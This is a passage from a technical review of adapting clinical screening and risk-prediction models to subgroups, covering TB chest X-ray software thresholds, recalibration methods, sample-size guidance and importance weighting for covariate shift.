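| From 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| From 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

The team chose a threshold of 32, which would have missed 7 of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88, or 26%. These counts include only cases scoring at least 28, because people who scored lower had a sputum test only if they had symptoms. The true share of missed cases is therefore higher at every threshold.

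*Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes what can happen when a programme sets the threshold without considering testing capacity. In the pilot phase of this Nigerian programme, 41% of people screened had a CAD4TB score of at least 40, which qualified them for a test. Including people flagged for other reasons, 43% qualified, an average of 96 people a day, but the machines could run only 32 tests. More than a third of the samples went to another site or missed the 48-hour target for results.

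Testing capacity can also change. The Manila project bought two more testing machines, and a larger budget for tests would justify a lower threshold. The last column of the table gives the number of tests needed to find one more case, which helps in deciding whether to lower the threshold.

### Separate thresholds for subgroups

If the aim is to find as many cases as possible with a fixed number of tests, the last test given in each group should have the same chance of being positive. Otherwise, moving tests from one group to another would find more cases. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to community screening in Uganda.

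Researchers screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over with qXR, a program that gives scores from 0 to 1. After the first five months, they asked everyone scoring at least 0.1 for a sputum sample and tested it with Xpert, a molecular test for tuberculosis. For each combination of age and sex, they fitted a rising curve that related the score to the chance of a positive test. From each curve, they read off the scores at which 1% and 2% of people would test positive, which correspond to 100 and 50 tests per case.

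| Group | Threshold at 1% positive | Threshold at 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Single threshold with the same overall specificity | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Women have higher thresholds than men of the same age because tuberculosis was about four times as common in men. Older people have higher thresholds because other lung conditions raise their scores. Tuberculosis was about equally common above and below age 40, but 26% of the older group scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger group.

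At a specificity of 96.1%, sensitivity was 76.9% with the four thresholds and 75.0% with the single threshold (p = 0.046). At 91.0% specificity, the sensitivities were 85.1% and 83.5%, not a statistically significant difference. Thresholds by sex alone gained less than a point, and thresholds by age alone gave no consistent gain. Because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured their accuracy on the same people, even the small gain may be an overestimate. The gain shrank to one point when they included the people screened in the first five months.

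The gains are small because few people score in the range where the thresholds differ. Of the 382 people with a positive test, 272 (71%) scored at least 0.9, above every threshold in the table. Of all the people screened, 83% scored below 0.1, under every threshold. Only 66 positive tests came from scores between 0.4 and 0.9. Switching to the new thresholds adds some of these cases and drops others. For example, an older woman with a score of 0.8 would be tested under the single threshold but not under the stratified ones.

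The sensitivities depend on Sung and colleagues' assumption that 0.1% of the people scoring below 0.1, whom nobody tested, would have been positive. If the share were 0.3%, the sensitivity of the stratified thresholds would fall from 76.9% to 63.8%, although their advantage over the single threshold would hardly change.

Including these low scorers raises specificity, since most of them are healthy people with normal X-rays. At a threshold of 0.1, the estimated specificity was 83.6% and the sensitivity 89.9%. Earlier studies of qXR found specificities from under 50% to 62% at about the same sensitivity, but they included only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* used a statistical model to account for untested people in a Kenyan survey, and similarly estimated 83.3% specificity at 95% sensitivity for an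 older version of CAD4TB. A threshold that seems to give too many false positives in a study of people with symptoms may therefore be acceptable in community screening.

Finding the most cases overall can also conflict with detecting cases equally well in each group. The Ugandan rule raises the threshold for women because fewer of them have tuberculosis. But Chen, Pan and colleagues cite a study in which CAD4TB detected only 88% of cases in women, compared with 98% in men. A higher threshold for women would widen that gap. A programme that wants equal sensitivity would lower the threshold for women and accept more tests per case found.

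*Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) describes a way to choose a threshold so that a shortlist contains, on average, at least as many true cases as the user specifies. The method uses labelled records to estimate a cautious lower limit on the number of cases shortlisted at each threshold, then picks the threshold that gives the shortest list while keeping this limit above the target. Running it separately in each group guarantees a minimum average number of cases from each. In simulations with US census data, it gave the shortest lists of any method that met the target. A single batch of people can still fall short of the target, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, because the guarantee holds only on average over many batches.

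### Where no threshold helps

People who come to a clinic with a cough are harder to sort than the general public because more of them have other lung conditions. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared seven products on 3,901 adults in seven countries who had coughed for at least two weeks. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Three products (CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR) reached WHO's minimum of 70%.

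Accuracy varied by country and subgroup. Setting a separate threshold for each population reduced this variation, except among people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and people with past tuberculosis. Patients at a clinic for people over 70 would all be in the 50-and-over group, and many would probably also have had tuberculosis.

Changing the threshold can compensate for scores that are all too high or too low in a group, but it can't separate cases from non-cases whose scores overlap. Chen, Pan and colleagues report that two products set to about 90% sensitivity had a specificity of about 60% in people without past tuberculosis and only 22–24% in those with it. A higher threshold would send fewer people with old scars for testing, but it would miss some of those whose tuberculosis had returned. The researchers suggest comparing the new X-ray with earlier ones, which adds information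 the score doesn't include.

HIV can make both false negatives and false positives more common. In a Zambian study that Chen, Pan and colleagues cite, one threshold gave 90% sensitivity and 72% specificity in people without HIV, but 82% and 65% in people with it. Lowering the threshold would recover sensitivity but further reduce specificity, which is already too low.

The problem is most serious in advanced HIV. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* describes a specialist clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, where doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 116 of 238 patients. At the national threshold of 0.5, the software detected half of these cases, and 30% of the 143 patients with normal scores had a tuberculosis diagnosis. Laboratory tests confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses, so the exact sensitivity is uncertain. But if the true rate of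 tuberculosis among patients with normal scores is anywhere near 30%, the clinic should test every patient whatever the score.

Adding patient information to the score may improve accuracy more than moving the threshold. In a retrospective analysis that Chen, Pan and colleagues cite, combining the software's score with age, sex, HIV status and past tuberculosis raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity. Nobody has yet tested that model, with its parameters fixed, in a new population.

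## Recalibrating the score on labelled subgroup data

A prevalence correction needs no labelled patients, but it relies on an assumption about how the clinic's population differs from the source. If the clinic gives the reference test to a sample of its own patients, it can instead recalibrate the tool by fitting a correction to their results. The correction converts the tool's reported risk into a new one using no other information about the patient, and the clinic doesn't need the training data or access to the model. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, lists recalibration alongside two more extensive kinds of update: revision, which re-estimates the effects of individual features, and extension, which adds new features.

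### Three kinds of recalibration

Let p be the reported risk, q the recalibrated risk and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) the log-odds. The usual formulas, from least to most flexible, are

intercept only: logit(q) = a + logit(p)

intercept and slope: logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

isotonic regression: logit(q) = g(logit(p)), where g is any function that never decreases

Intercept recalibration estimates one number, a, and multiplies everyone's odds by e^a. A prevalence correction has the same form, but in intercept recalibration the clinic chooses a so that the average recalibrated risk equals the rate of disease observed in the labelled sample. This corrects risks that are too high or too low overall, whatever the cause. If the sample contains few cases, a will be wrong by chance, and everyone's risk will be wrong in the same direction.

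Adding a slope means estimating two numbers, the intercept and the slope. A slope below 1 corrects risks that are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, a common problem when the developers had little data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* warns that correcting the intercept alone will typically not be enough for a model developed on a small sample. The slope can overfit because it depends heavily on patients with extreme scores, so one or two unexpected cases among the lowest scorers can flatten it for everyone. If the tool reports an abnormality score s instead of a risk, the clinic can fit logit(q) = a + b × s, which is called Platt scaling.

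Isotonic regression corrects a curved relation between score and risk without assuming the shape of the curve. The clinic sorts its patients by score and treats each one as a group with an observed rate of 0 or 1. Whenever a group has a higher rate than the next group up, the procedure merges the two and gives them their joint rate, until the rates never fall as the score rises. It estimates one rate for each group left at the end, and the number of groups tends to grow with the sample. The estimated rates follow chance patterns as readily as real ones. For example, everyone who scores below the lowest-scoring patient with the condition gets a risk of exactly zero.

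Suppose the clinic tests 500 patients, who fall into four groups by reported risk. The tool predicts 39.5 cases, and 50 occur.

| Reported risk | Patients | Cases | Observed rate | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 150 | 14 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 9.0% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 9.2% |
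| 40% | 50 | 21 | 42.0% | 47.8% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

Intercept recalibration gives a = 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 1.37. The predicted total is now right, but the lowest risks are still too low and the highest is too high. Fitting a slope as well gives a = −0.18 and b = 0.76 and reduces both errors. Isotonic regression merges the two middle groups because the 5% group had a slightly higher rate than the 10% group. It fits these 500 patients best, but the merger is probably due to chance, since the 9 cases in the 10% group are well within normal variation around the 13.6 that the intercept and slope predict. If the clinic refers everyone with a risk of at least 10%, it would stop referring the 10% group after isotonic regression, but not after recalibration with a slope.

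### Effects on ranking

If b is positive, the intercept and slope formulas never change the order of two patients, so the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression can give two patients the same risk but can't swap them. In the example, the AUC is 0.75 before and after each of the three methods. If the tool ranks people over 70 badly, recalibration gives them more accurate risk estimates, but a clinic with a fixed number of tests would still test mostly the same people.

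Fitting a separate recalibration map to each subgroup can change how people from different groups rank against each other. The eFalls score, for instance, predicted far too few falls for working-age patients with a learning disability and somewhat too few for the others. Separate intercepts would multiply the odds by roughly 6 in the first group and 1.3 in the second. A predicted risk of 2% for someone with a learning disability would rise to about 11%, while a risk of 5% for someone without one would rise to about 6%, reversing their order. The AUC across the whole cohort could therefore rise, but the AUC within each group would stay the same.

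A clinic that sees only people over 70 can gain from this only if it divides its patients further, for example by age band or kidney disease. It then has to fit each map to a fraction of the 50 cases.

### A score carried forward eight years

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how many labels each kind of update needs. Their score identifies US school students who report having attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to the 2015 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, an anonymous questionnaire for grades 9 to 12. The predictors were 14 questions on subjects such as bullying, sadness, sleep and alcohol, with no direct questions about suicide. They then froze the score and applied it to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys. Across the five surveys, 6,855 of the 68,682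 students who answered the question about suicide attempts reported one.

Ma and colleagues studied a shift over time in a national population, not a shift between subgroups. The score doesn't use sex, ethnicity or sexual identity, and they say that their study can't assess calibration within such groups.

| Survey | Students reporting an attempt | AUC | Observed / predicted attempts | Intercept error, frozen score | Median intercept error after recalibrating the intercept on 1,000 labels |
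|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.4% | 0.860 | 0.83 | 0.266 | 0.041 |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 0.856 | 0.92 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 0.852 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 0.860 | 0.90 | 0.148 | 0.055 |

The AUC was 0.859 in 2015 and hardly changed afterwards, and the calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.01. But the score overpredicted attempts in three of the four later surveys, by 21% in 2017.

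A prevalence correction would have made the score's overprediction worse in 2019 and 2023. Attempts were more common in those years than in 2015, so the correction would have raised everyone's predicted odds by about 4% and 12%, respectively. The researchers' decomposition shows why the score was too high. Students' answers to the 14 questions changed in ways that should have raised the average risk by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points in every survey, but in 2017, 2019 and 2023 students with the same answers were less likely to report an attempt than in 2015.

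For each later survey, the researchers drew samples of 250 to 4,000 labelled students, used them to recalibrate the score or refit all its coefficients, and tested the result on students from other sampling areas. They did this 50 times for each survey and sample size. They decided in advance to call a run closely calibrated if the remaining intercept error was at most 0.10 and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. An intercept error of 0.10 changes a risk of 10% to about 9% or 11%. Nobody has validated this margin for clinical use.

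With 1,000 labels, which included about 80 to 115 attempts, the shares of runs that met the rule were as follows.

| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The slope needed no correction, so estimating it only added noise. Refitting did worse still with 250 labels, which included only 19 to 27 attempts, and lowered the median AUC by 0.036 to 0.043. Intercept recalibration had a higher AUC and a lower Brier score than refitting in all 50 runs for every survey. Changing the strength of the penalty didn't solve this problem. The researchers did not test a Bayesian update that starts from the old coefficients. With 2,000 labels, intercept recalibration met the rule in 92–100% of runs, and with 4,000 in 98–100%.

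In 2021, the frozen score already met the rule. Intercept recalibration on 1,000 labels made it fail the rule in 16% of runs and raised the typical error from 0.030 to 0.055. Starting from a newer model was no more reliable. Ma and colleagues also fitted the score to each survey and applied it to the next, and only one of the three resulting models met the rule.

The relation between the number of cases and the error in the intercept should also hold in a subgroup, because it doesn't depend on what caused the shift. Correcting the intercept alone worked best here because the score's slope and ranking had not changed. It may not work best for a subgroup such as patients at a clinic for people over 70, where one or both may have changed.

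### Foundation models and small local samples

Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that don't have to be fitted to local records, which makes them attractive where records are few. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three of them (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with a penalised logistic regression. The patients were simulated, so their true risks were known. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan in October 2026, before the main run. The main measure was the average gap between the predicted risk and a smoothed curve of the true risk.

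The study also recalibrated each model on 100 or 500 "local" patients. In the simulations, these patients came from the same population as the development data, so the results show how much recalibration improves or worsens a model's performance when the population has not shifted.

- With 100 local patients, every kind of recalibration made models developed on 500 patients worse. In one scenario where 10% of patients had the outcome, the gap for TabPFN-3.5 rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points after intercept and slope recalibration. That sample would have contained about ten cases.
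- With 500 local patients, intercept recalibration and intercept and slope recalibration left the gap for those models unchanged or slightly smaller. The large gains came where the original model was poor. For a logistic regression developed on 200 patients with about six cases, the gap fell from 1.9 points to 0.8.
- For models developed on 3,000 patients, intercept and slope recalibration on 500 more usually did harm. It widened the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points for the logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2.
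- Isotonic regression was the worst choice with either sample size.

In an exploratory analysis, Ebrahim then applied the models to real patients. In two cases, outcome rates differed greatly between the development data and the new population. Among stroke patients, 80% died or became dependent in the development data and 55% in the new population. Among patients with sepsis, 4.9% and 19% died in hospital. Every model was poorly calibrated in the new population, with an average gap between predicted and observed risk of 20–22 percentage points for stroke and 12–14 for sepsis. Recalibrating the intercept and slope on 500 local patients reduced the gap to 1.4–2.3 points for stroke and 2.5–3.3 for sepsis. Recalibrating on 100 patients reduced it less.

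After recalibration on 500 patients, a goodness-of-fit test still rejected the models in 37–100% of the repeated samples, depending on the outcome. Large test sets can reveal errors too small to affect a decision, so these rejections don't show that the models were unusable. But passing such a test is also weak evidence that a model is well calibrated. In the simulations, Ebrahim tried a rule that recalibrated a model if one test found an intercept or slope error, then flagged it if a second test still found misfit. The flags were correct in 86–88% of cases, but only about half of the recalibrated models without a flag were adequately calibrated.

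### American heart-risk equations in China

Researchers have long recalibrated heart-risk equations for use in other countries. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* describes a 2003 study of the American Framingham score. The ten-year rate of coronary events was 8.0% among men in the Framingham data and 1.5% among men in a Chinese cohort. Replacing the American averages for risk and risk-factor levels with Chinese ones made the predictions much more accurate.

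van Daalen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, explain why this kind of correction often works. Risk factors such as smoking have similar relative effects across populations, so different scores tend to rank people similarly, while the average risk varies. The average can even come from routine statistics instead of individual records. WHO's cardiovascular risk charts are calibrated to 21 world regions in this way.

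Correcting the average is not always enough, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*. They followed 79,497 adults aged 40–79 in the Kailuan study in China for ten years, during which 4,425 had a first heart attack or ischaemic stroke. They recalibrated each equation on 60% of the cohort and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results in men for the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), published in the United States in 2013. These equations model the time to an event, so the corrections act on the log of the event rate instead of the log-odds, but they work in the same way.

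| | Observed / predicted events | Slope | Average error | Discrimination (C-index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all men | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.6 points | 0.675 |
| Average corrected, test set | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 points | 0.677 |
| Average and slope corrected, test set | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.3 points | 0.677 |

The C-index is a version of the AUC for time-to-event data, and recalibration left it unchanged. A slope of 0.65 means that a difference in risk factors that doubled the event rate in the American equation raised it by only about 57% among the Kailuan men. Correcting only the average therefore left predicted risks too high for high-risk men. The researchers suggest that relative effects may differ because strokes make up a larger share of cardiovascular disease in China than in Western countries. The slope for men was estimated from 2,388 cases, so its difference from 1 is unlikely to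 be due to chance.

Using the corrected equation to decide which men should take statins gave a better balance of benefit and harm than using the original, even though both equations ranked the men in the same order. Doctors prescribe statins when the predicted risk is above a fixed threshold, so that prediction needs to be accurate.

Equations developed locally were not always well calibrated. China-PAR, developed in China, predicted almost twice as many events among the Kailuan women as occurred. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a Korean equation to 9,532 Chinese adults in *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations*. Its predicted total was within 3% of the observed one, but its calibration slope was only 0.59, which means the individual predicted risks were far too extreme. This evidence is weaker because the study had 114 events and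 relied partly on self-reported diagnoses.

A recalibrated equation can still be wrong for some groups. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that recalibration improved the Pooled Cohort Equations across sexes and ethnic groups in one Singapore cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equations still misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

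### Choosing by the number of cases

The precision of recalibration depends on the number of cases, or of non-cases if they are rarer. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give the standard errors. With w = q(1 − q) for each patient, x = logit(p) and x̄ the average of x weighted by w, they can be written as

standard error of a (intercept only) = 1 / √(sum of w)

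standard error of b = 1 / √(sum of w × (x − x̄)²)

If the disease is uncommon, each patient's w is close to their risk, so the sum of w is a little less than the number of cases. The standard error of a is then roughly 1/√cases, however many patients the clinic tested to find them.

In the worked example, the standard error of a is 0.17 and the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about 0 to 0.64, so 50 cases are barely enough to show that the risks need correcting. For the slope of 0.76, the interval is about 0.53 to 0.99. The standard error of the slope also depends on the spread of the scores, so the slope is harder to estimate in a subgroup of people with similar scores. Pavlou and colleagues calculate that a standard error below 0.15 requires 50–100 cases for the intercept and 40–280 for the slope, depending on the prevalence and on how well the tool ranks people.

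Estimating the intercept helps on average only if the true error is larger than the standard error of the estimate. With 50 cases, the odds have to be wrong by nearly a fifth. The suicide-attempt score's error in 2021 was below this threshold, so updating the score did more harm than good.

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, found a similar pattern when predicting deaths after heart attacks. They updated a published model on samples ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths, and preferred the simple updates. They advised re-estimating the coefficients only when the sample is relatively large, and even then pulling the new coefficients towards their recalibrated values.

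A rough guide for the clinic follows from these studies.

| Cases in the labelled sample | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Leave the risks alone, or correct them using a prevalence survey if label shift is plausible |
| 20 to 100 | Intercept only, if the error is clearly larger than 1/√cases |
| 100 to 300 | Intercept, plus a slope if its interval excludes 1 |
| Several hundred | Isotonic regression or a smooth curve, if the relation is clearly curved |

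The last row is the least certain. Isotonic regression did worst in Ebrahim's simulations, even with 500 patients and a 30% event rate (about 150 cases). Riley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 200 cases and 200 non-cases just to draw a calibration curve, but they treat it only as a starting point.

A clinic can also calculate the sample size needed to meet a chosen target. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, suggest requiring a high probability, such as 90%, that the final slope will be between 0.9 and 1.1. In the worked example, that would take about 3,300 patients, including about 330 cases. A tool that ranks people better would need fewer.

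Some researchers use a closed testing procedure to choose how much of the model to update. It compares a fully refitted model with the original, then with the intercept update, then with the intercept and slope update, and selects the first one that the refitted model doesn't significantly improve on. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* describes its use on models that predict death after heart-valve replacement. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that it made fewer updates than recalibrating or refitting on a fixed schedule. With few cases, the procedure tends to keep the original model because it can't detect miscalibration, so keeping the model is not evidence that it is well calibrated.

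A sample that needs weights, such as one that includes only some of the low scorers, also gives less information than an equally weighted sample with the same number of cases. Ma and colleagues weighted samples of 1,000 students to represent the country, and each gave only about as much information as 380 to 640 equally weighted students.

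## Reweighting the training data toward the subgroup

Recalibration can't improve the ranking within a subgroup, so if the tool ranks people over 70 badly, the model itself has to change. The developers can do this without new labelled data by refitting the model on their existing records, with more weight on those that resemble the clinic's patients. They need the original training data and either a sample of the clinic's unlabelled records or a good description of its patients.

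### The importance weight

Let p(x) be the frequency of features x in the source population and q(x) their frequency at the clinic. The importance weight of a record is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Suppose 80% of a clinic's visitors are over 70, compared with 5% of the source population, and the mix of features within each age group is the same in both. Each record from a person over 70 then gets a weight of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each record from a younger person gets 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21.

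With many features, the developers can estimate the weights with the source-target classifier described earlier. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pooled record comes from the clinic are

odds of clinic given x = w(x) × (number of clinic records / number of source records)

With 10,000 source records and 1,000 clinic records, the pool contains 500 older people from the source and 800 from the clinic. The odds that an older record came from the clinic are 1.6, and dividing them by 1,000/10,000 gives 16 again. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the odds are proportional to the weights even if nobody knows what fraction of each population the samples represent. The unknown constant doesn't matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which model fits best. If the fit penalizes large coefficients, though, the developers should rescale the weights to average 1,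 since larger weights would weaken the penalty.

The developers then refit the model, multiplying each source record's loss by its weight. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) lists this among the methods for tailoring clinical prediction models to a target population, but says that researchers have rarely used it for such models.

### Why the weighted loss equals the target loss

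Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on a person with features x and outcome y. Summing over all x and y,

target loss = Σ q(x) × P_target(y | x) × ℓ(x, y)

= Σ q(x) × P_source(y | x) × ℓ(x, y)

= Σ p(x) × w(x) × P_source(y | x) × ℓ(x, y)

The step from the first line to the second replaces the clinic's risks with the source's, which is valid only under covariate shift. The step from the second line to the third uses only the definition of w(x), but it requires the source population to include every kind of person seen at the clinic. The last line is the average of w(x) × ℓ(x, y) over the source population, which the developers can estimate from their own records.

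This replacement fails under concept shift because the weighted loss corresponds to a hypothetical population with the clinic's features and the source's risks. In the earlier example, a blood marker means a 20% risk in the source but only 10% at the clinic. Records with the same features get the same weight, so the risk in the weighted data is still 20%, and the refitted model will predict 20%.

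Weights that also depend on the outcome can correct some of these changes. If 15% of the clinic's over-70s have the disease, compared with 10% in the source, and group-label shift holds, the developers can multiply the weights of older cases by 15/10 = 1.5 and those of older non-cases by 85/90 ≈ 0.94, so that the weighted older records have a prevalence of 15%. The developers need to get the 15% from a survey or estimate it with the methods for correcting prevalence.

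### What the weights cost

Weighting makes a few records count for a lot, so the fitted model depends more on chance features of those records. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 500 records weighted at 16 and 9,500 at 0.21, the effective sample size is 10,000² / 128,421, or about 780. The 200 cases in the data, 50 of them in older people, are equivalent to about 54 equally weighted cases. That is hardly more than the 50 cases that were barely enough to show that one intercept needed correcting, and a model with many features has far more parameters to estimate.

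If all the clinic's patients are over 70, the weights are 20 for older records and zero for younger ones, so exact weighting means training on the 500 older records alone. The developers lose everything the model could have learned from the younger records, including patterns that are the same at all ages.

Less extreme weights keep more of this information. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Another method raises the weights to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (exact weighting). The results below are for the clinic with 80% older visitors.

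| Weighting | Older record | Younger record | Older people's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Power of 0.5 (square root) | 4 | 0.46 | 31% | 4,040 |
| Clipped at 5 | 5 | 0.21 | 56% | 1,570 |
| Exact | 16 | 0.21 | 80% | 780 |

Softer weights introduce bias. Clipping the weights, for example, fits the model as if 56% of the clinic's visitors were over 70. But the resulting model has less variance, so it would change less if the developers had collected different records.

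### Finding the best compromise

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work out the best compromise for a simple case. Two groups have the same slopes in a linear regression but different intercepts, and the model doesn't know who belongs to which group. The share of the total weight that minimises the expected error is approximately

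best share for the group = (target share + η × source share) / (1 + η)

η = σ²(d + 1) / [n × gap² × source share × (1 − source share)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, d is the number of features, n is the number of records and gap is the difference between the two intercepts. Suppose there are 20 features and the gap is half the standard deviation of the noise. For a target with 80% older people, the best share is 79% with 100,000 records, 69% with 10,000 and 32% with 1,000. For a target of only older people, it is 86% with 10,000 records, so each younger record should still get a weight of 0.15.

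Developers don't know the gap in advance, so Holstege and colleagues search for the best weights. They fit the model to part of the training data with some choice of group weights, then measure its loss on the rest using exact weights. They adjust the group weights to reduce this loss and refit the model, repeating until the loss stops falling.

They tried this with five existing weighting methods on two image datasets and one text dataset, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network. Tuned weights improved accuracy significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 combinations, but the gain exceeded one percentage point in only five, and the largest was 5.6 points. On one dataset, they also discarded some of the data, and the gain peaked when they kept about a tenth of the records. It fell when they kept only a twentieth, probably because the validation set had become too small.

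This is a serious limit for small subgroups. If the tool's developers set aside a fifth of their 10,000 records, the validation set contains 100 older people, ten of whom have the disease. Ten cases are too few to tell reliably whether a weight of 5 is better than a weight of 16. Ordinary cross-validation would use more cases, but it measures performance on the source population. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a weighted version that corrects this bias, with the same loss of precision.

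Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit linear models with several powers from 0 to 1 and average them, setting each model's share with a formula that estimates the error in the target. In simulations, their method often did better than rules that select a single power. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for weights that match key statistics of the target data while staying as close as possible to equal. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) compresses the features into a smaller learned representation and estimates the weights there. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

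### Models that already fit both groups

Weighting helps by changing which errors the model makes, so it helps little when the model can fit everyone well. If the model can represent the true relation between features and outcome, the unweighted fit approaches that relation as the data grow, whatever the mix of patients, and weighting only adds variance. Shimodaira studied weighting for covariate shift in 2000, and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains why such a well-specified model doesn't need the correction. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that no method can improve on the error rate of the unweighted fit in this case.

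Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate both situations with simulated data. The outcome followed a curve in one feature, and people with high values of that feature were more common in the target. They fitted a model with the correct curve and one with a straight line, each with and without weights, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows the average squared error in the target.

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted |
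|---|---|---|
| Correct curve | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line | 66.3 | 58.0 |

About 45 of each figure is noise that no model could predict. Weighting therefore removed a little over a third of the straight line's avoidable error, while switching to the correct curve removed nearly all of it. This suggests adding features to the screening tool before trying weights. For example, if a blood marker is less informative in people over 70, a logistic regression with one coefficient for the marker will mostly fit younger people. Weights would improve the fit for older people but worsen it for younger people. Adding an interaction term between age and the marker lets the same model fit both groups, and the 9,500 younger records still help to estimate the other coefficients.

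No real model is exactly right, and 50 older cases may be too few to estimate many extra terms. Weighting is therefore most useful when the model is simple and developers can't fix its errors in the subgroup by adding terms.

### Networks that can fit every record

Weights can also lose their effect in large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), by Byrd and Lipton, tested weights between 256:1 and 1:256. They had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. A network that classifies every training record correctly can push all the losses towards zero, where multiplying them by a weight makes little difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), by Xu, Ye and Ruan, gives a mathematical account of why the effect fades.

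L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, restored part of the effect of reweighting in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. This makes the effect hard to control, because the influence of a weight of 16 then depends on the strength of a penalty that the developers chose for other reasons.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated some of these tests on a smaller scale. Networks trained to tell cats from dogs made nearly the same predictions after about 230 passes through the data, across weights from 128:1 to 1:128. On a simpler problem, the weights still affected a logistic regression at the end of training because the model couldn't separate the two classes. Vo also tested covariate shift and found almost no gain from weighting, but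 this is weak evidence because all the networks in that test were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

Stopping training early can preserve the effect of reweighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with only ten. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare ones by step 150, but didn't begin to distinguish the rare digits until step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same point, so weights change only the order in which the network learns. The rare groups were outcomes the network had to predict, so the experiment doesn't show how well this approach works for a subgroup such as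 older patients.

### Training for the worst group

Importance weights require a known target. Developers who supply many clinics may not have a single one, and some use group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead. DRO trains the model to minimise the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. After each batch of records, it updates the weight of every group by the rule

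new weight ∝ old weight × exp(step size × group's loss)

It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats both steps.

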